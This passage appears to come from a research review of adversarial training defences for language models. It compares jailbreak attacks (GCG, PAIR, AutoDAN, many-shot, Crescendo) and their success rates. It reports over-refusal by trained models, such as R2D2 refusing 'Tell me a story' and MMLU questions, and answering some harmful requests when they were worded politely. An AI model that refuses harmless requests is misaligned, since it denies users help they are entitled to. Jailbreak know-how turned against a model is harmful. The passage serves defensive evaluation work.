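Some of the robustness measured in MixAT's models may come from a general reluctance to answer, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The models answered 94 to 99 per cent of the XSTest requests before training and 40 to 74 per cent afterwards. Robustness doesn't seem to require all of this reluctance. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr that differed only in random seed had the same at-least-one rate, 12.5 per cent, but answered 62.8, 74.0 and 88.4 per cent of the XSTest requests. An evaluator could therefore train several versions and keep one that refuses less.

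In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give the hardest attacks more weight during training. Attacks on one of their Llama 3 models had an average success rate of zero, but the model answered only 65 per cent of 40 simple harmless requests. The attacks tested also did not include PAIR, TAP or PAP, which had been the most successful against CAT.

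Adversarial training can make a model's answers worse without turning them into refusals. When Fu and Wang trained Mistral 7B with CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 75 to 7 per cent and PAIR's from 56 to 12. But the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model also fell, from 91 to 16 per cent. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 71 to 21 per cent, and the preference rate fell only from 91 to 77. A fair comparison of defences should therefore hold usefulness roughly constant.

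*CHASE* (2026) trains a model on attacks discovered by reinforcement learning and finds that its excess refusals concentrate on fiction and role-play, which many jailbreaks also use. An average refusal rate across all requests could hide a serious loss for people who write stories.

Standard knowledge tests can miss over-refusal because evaluators often run them without the chat template, which they normally use for safety tests. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the Zephyr model trained by Xhonneux and colleagues refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

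R2D2 also refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Most of its harmful training requests were commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar as well as their content. It also answered some harmful requests when they were worded politely. *AdversariaLLM* raises a similar concern that a model may be both more robust and more cautious under the system message used in training than under another. An evaluator should therefore test attacks and harmless requests with the same template and system message, then repeat both tests with a different message.

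The attacks in these comparisons were all single-turn, so they give little evidence of how well the models resist an attack that builds over several turns. The closest test to a multi-turn attack put 64 examples of compliance before the request in a single prompt. It never succeeded against the CAT models but worked 17.5 per cent of the time on the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini, which had stopped GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR completely. CAT and MixAT also train on requests that state the harmful aim in one message, whereas Crescendo's last message may look harmless without the earlier turns.
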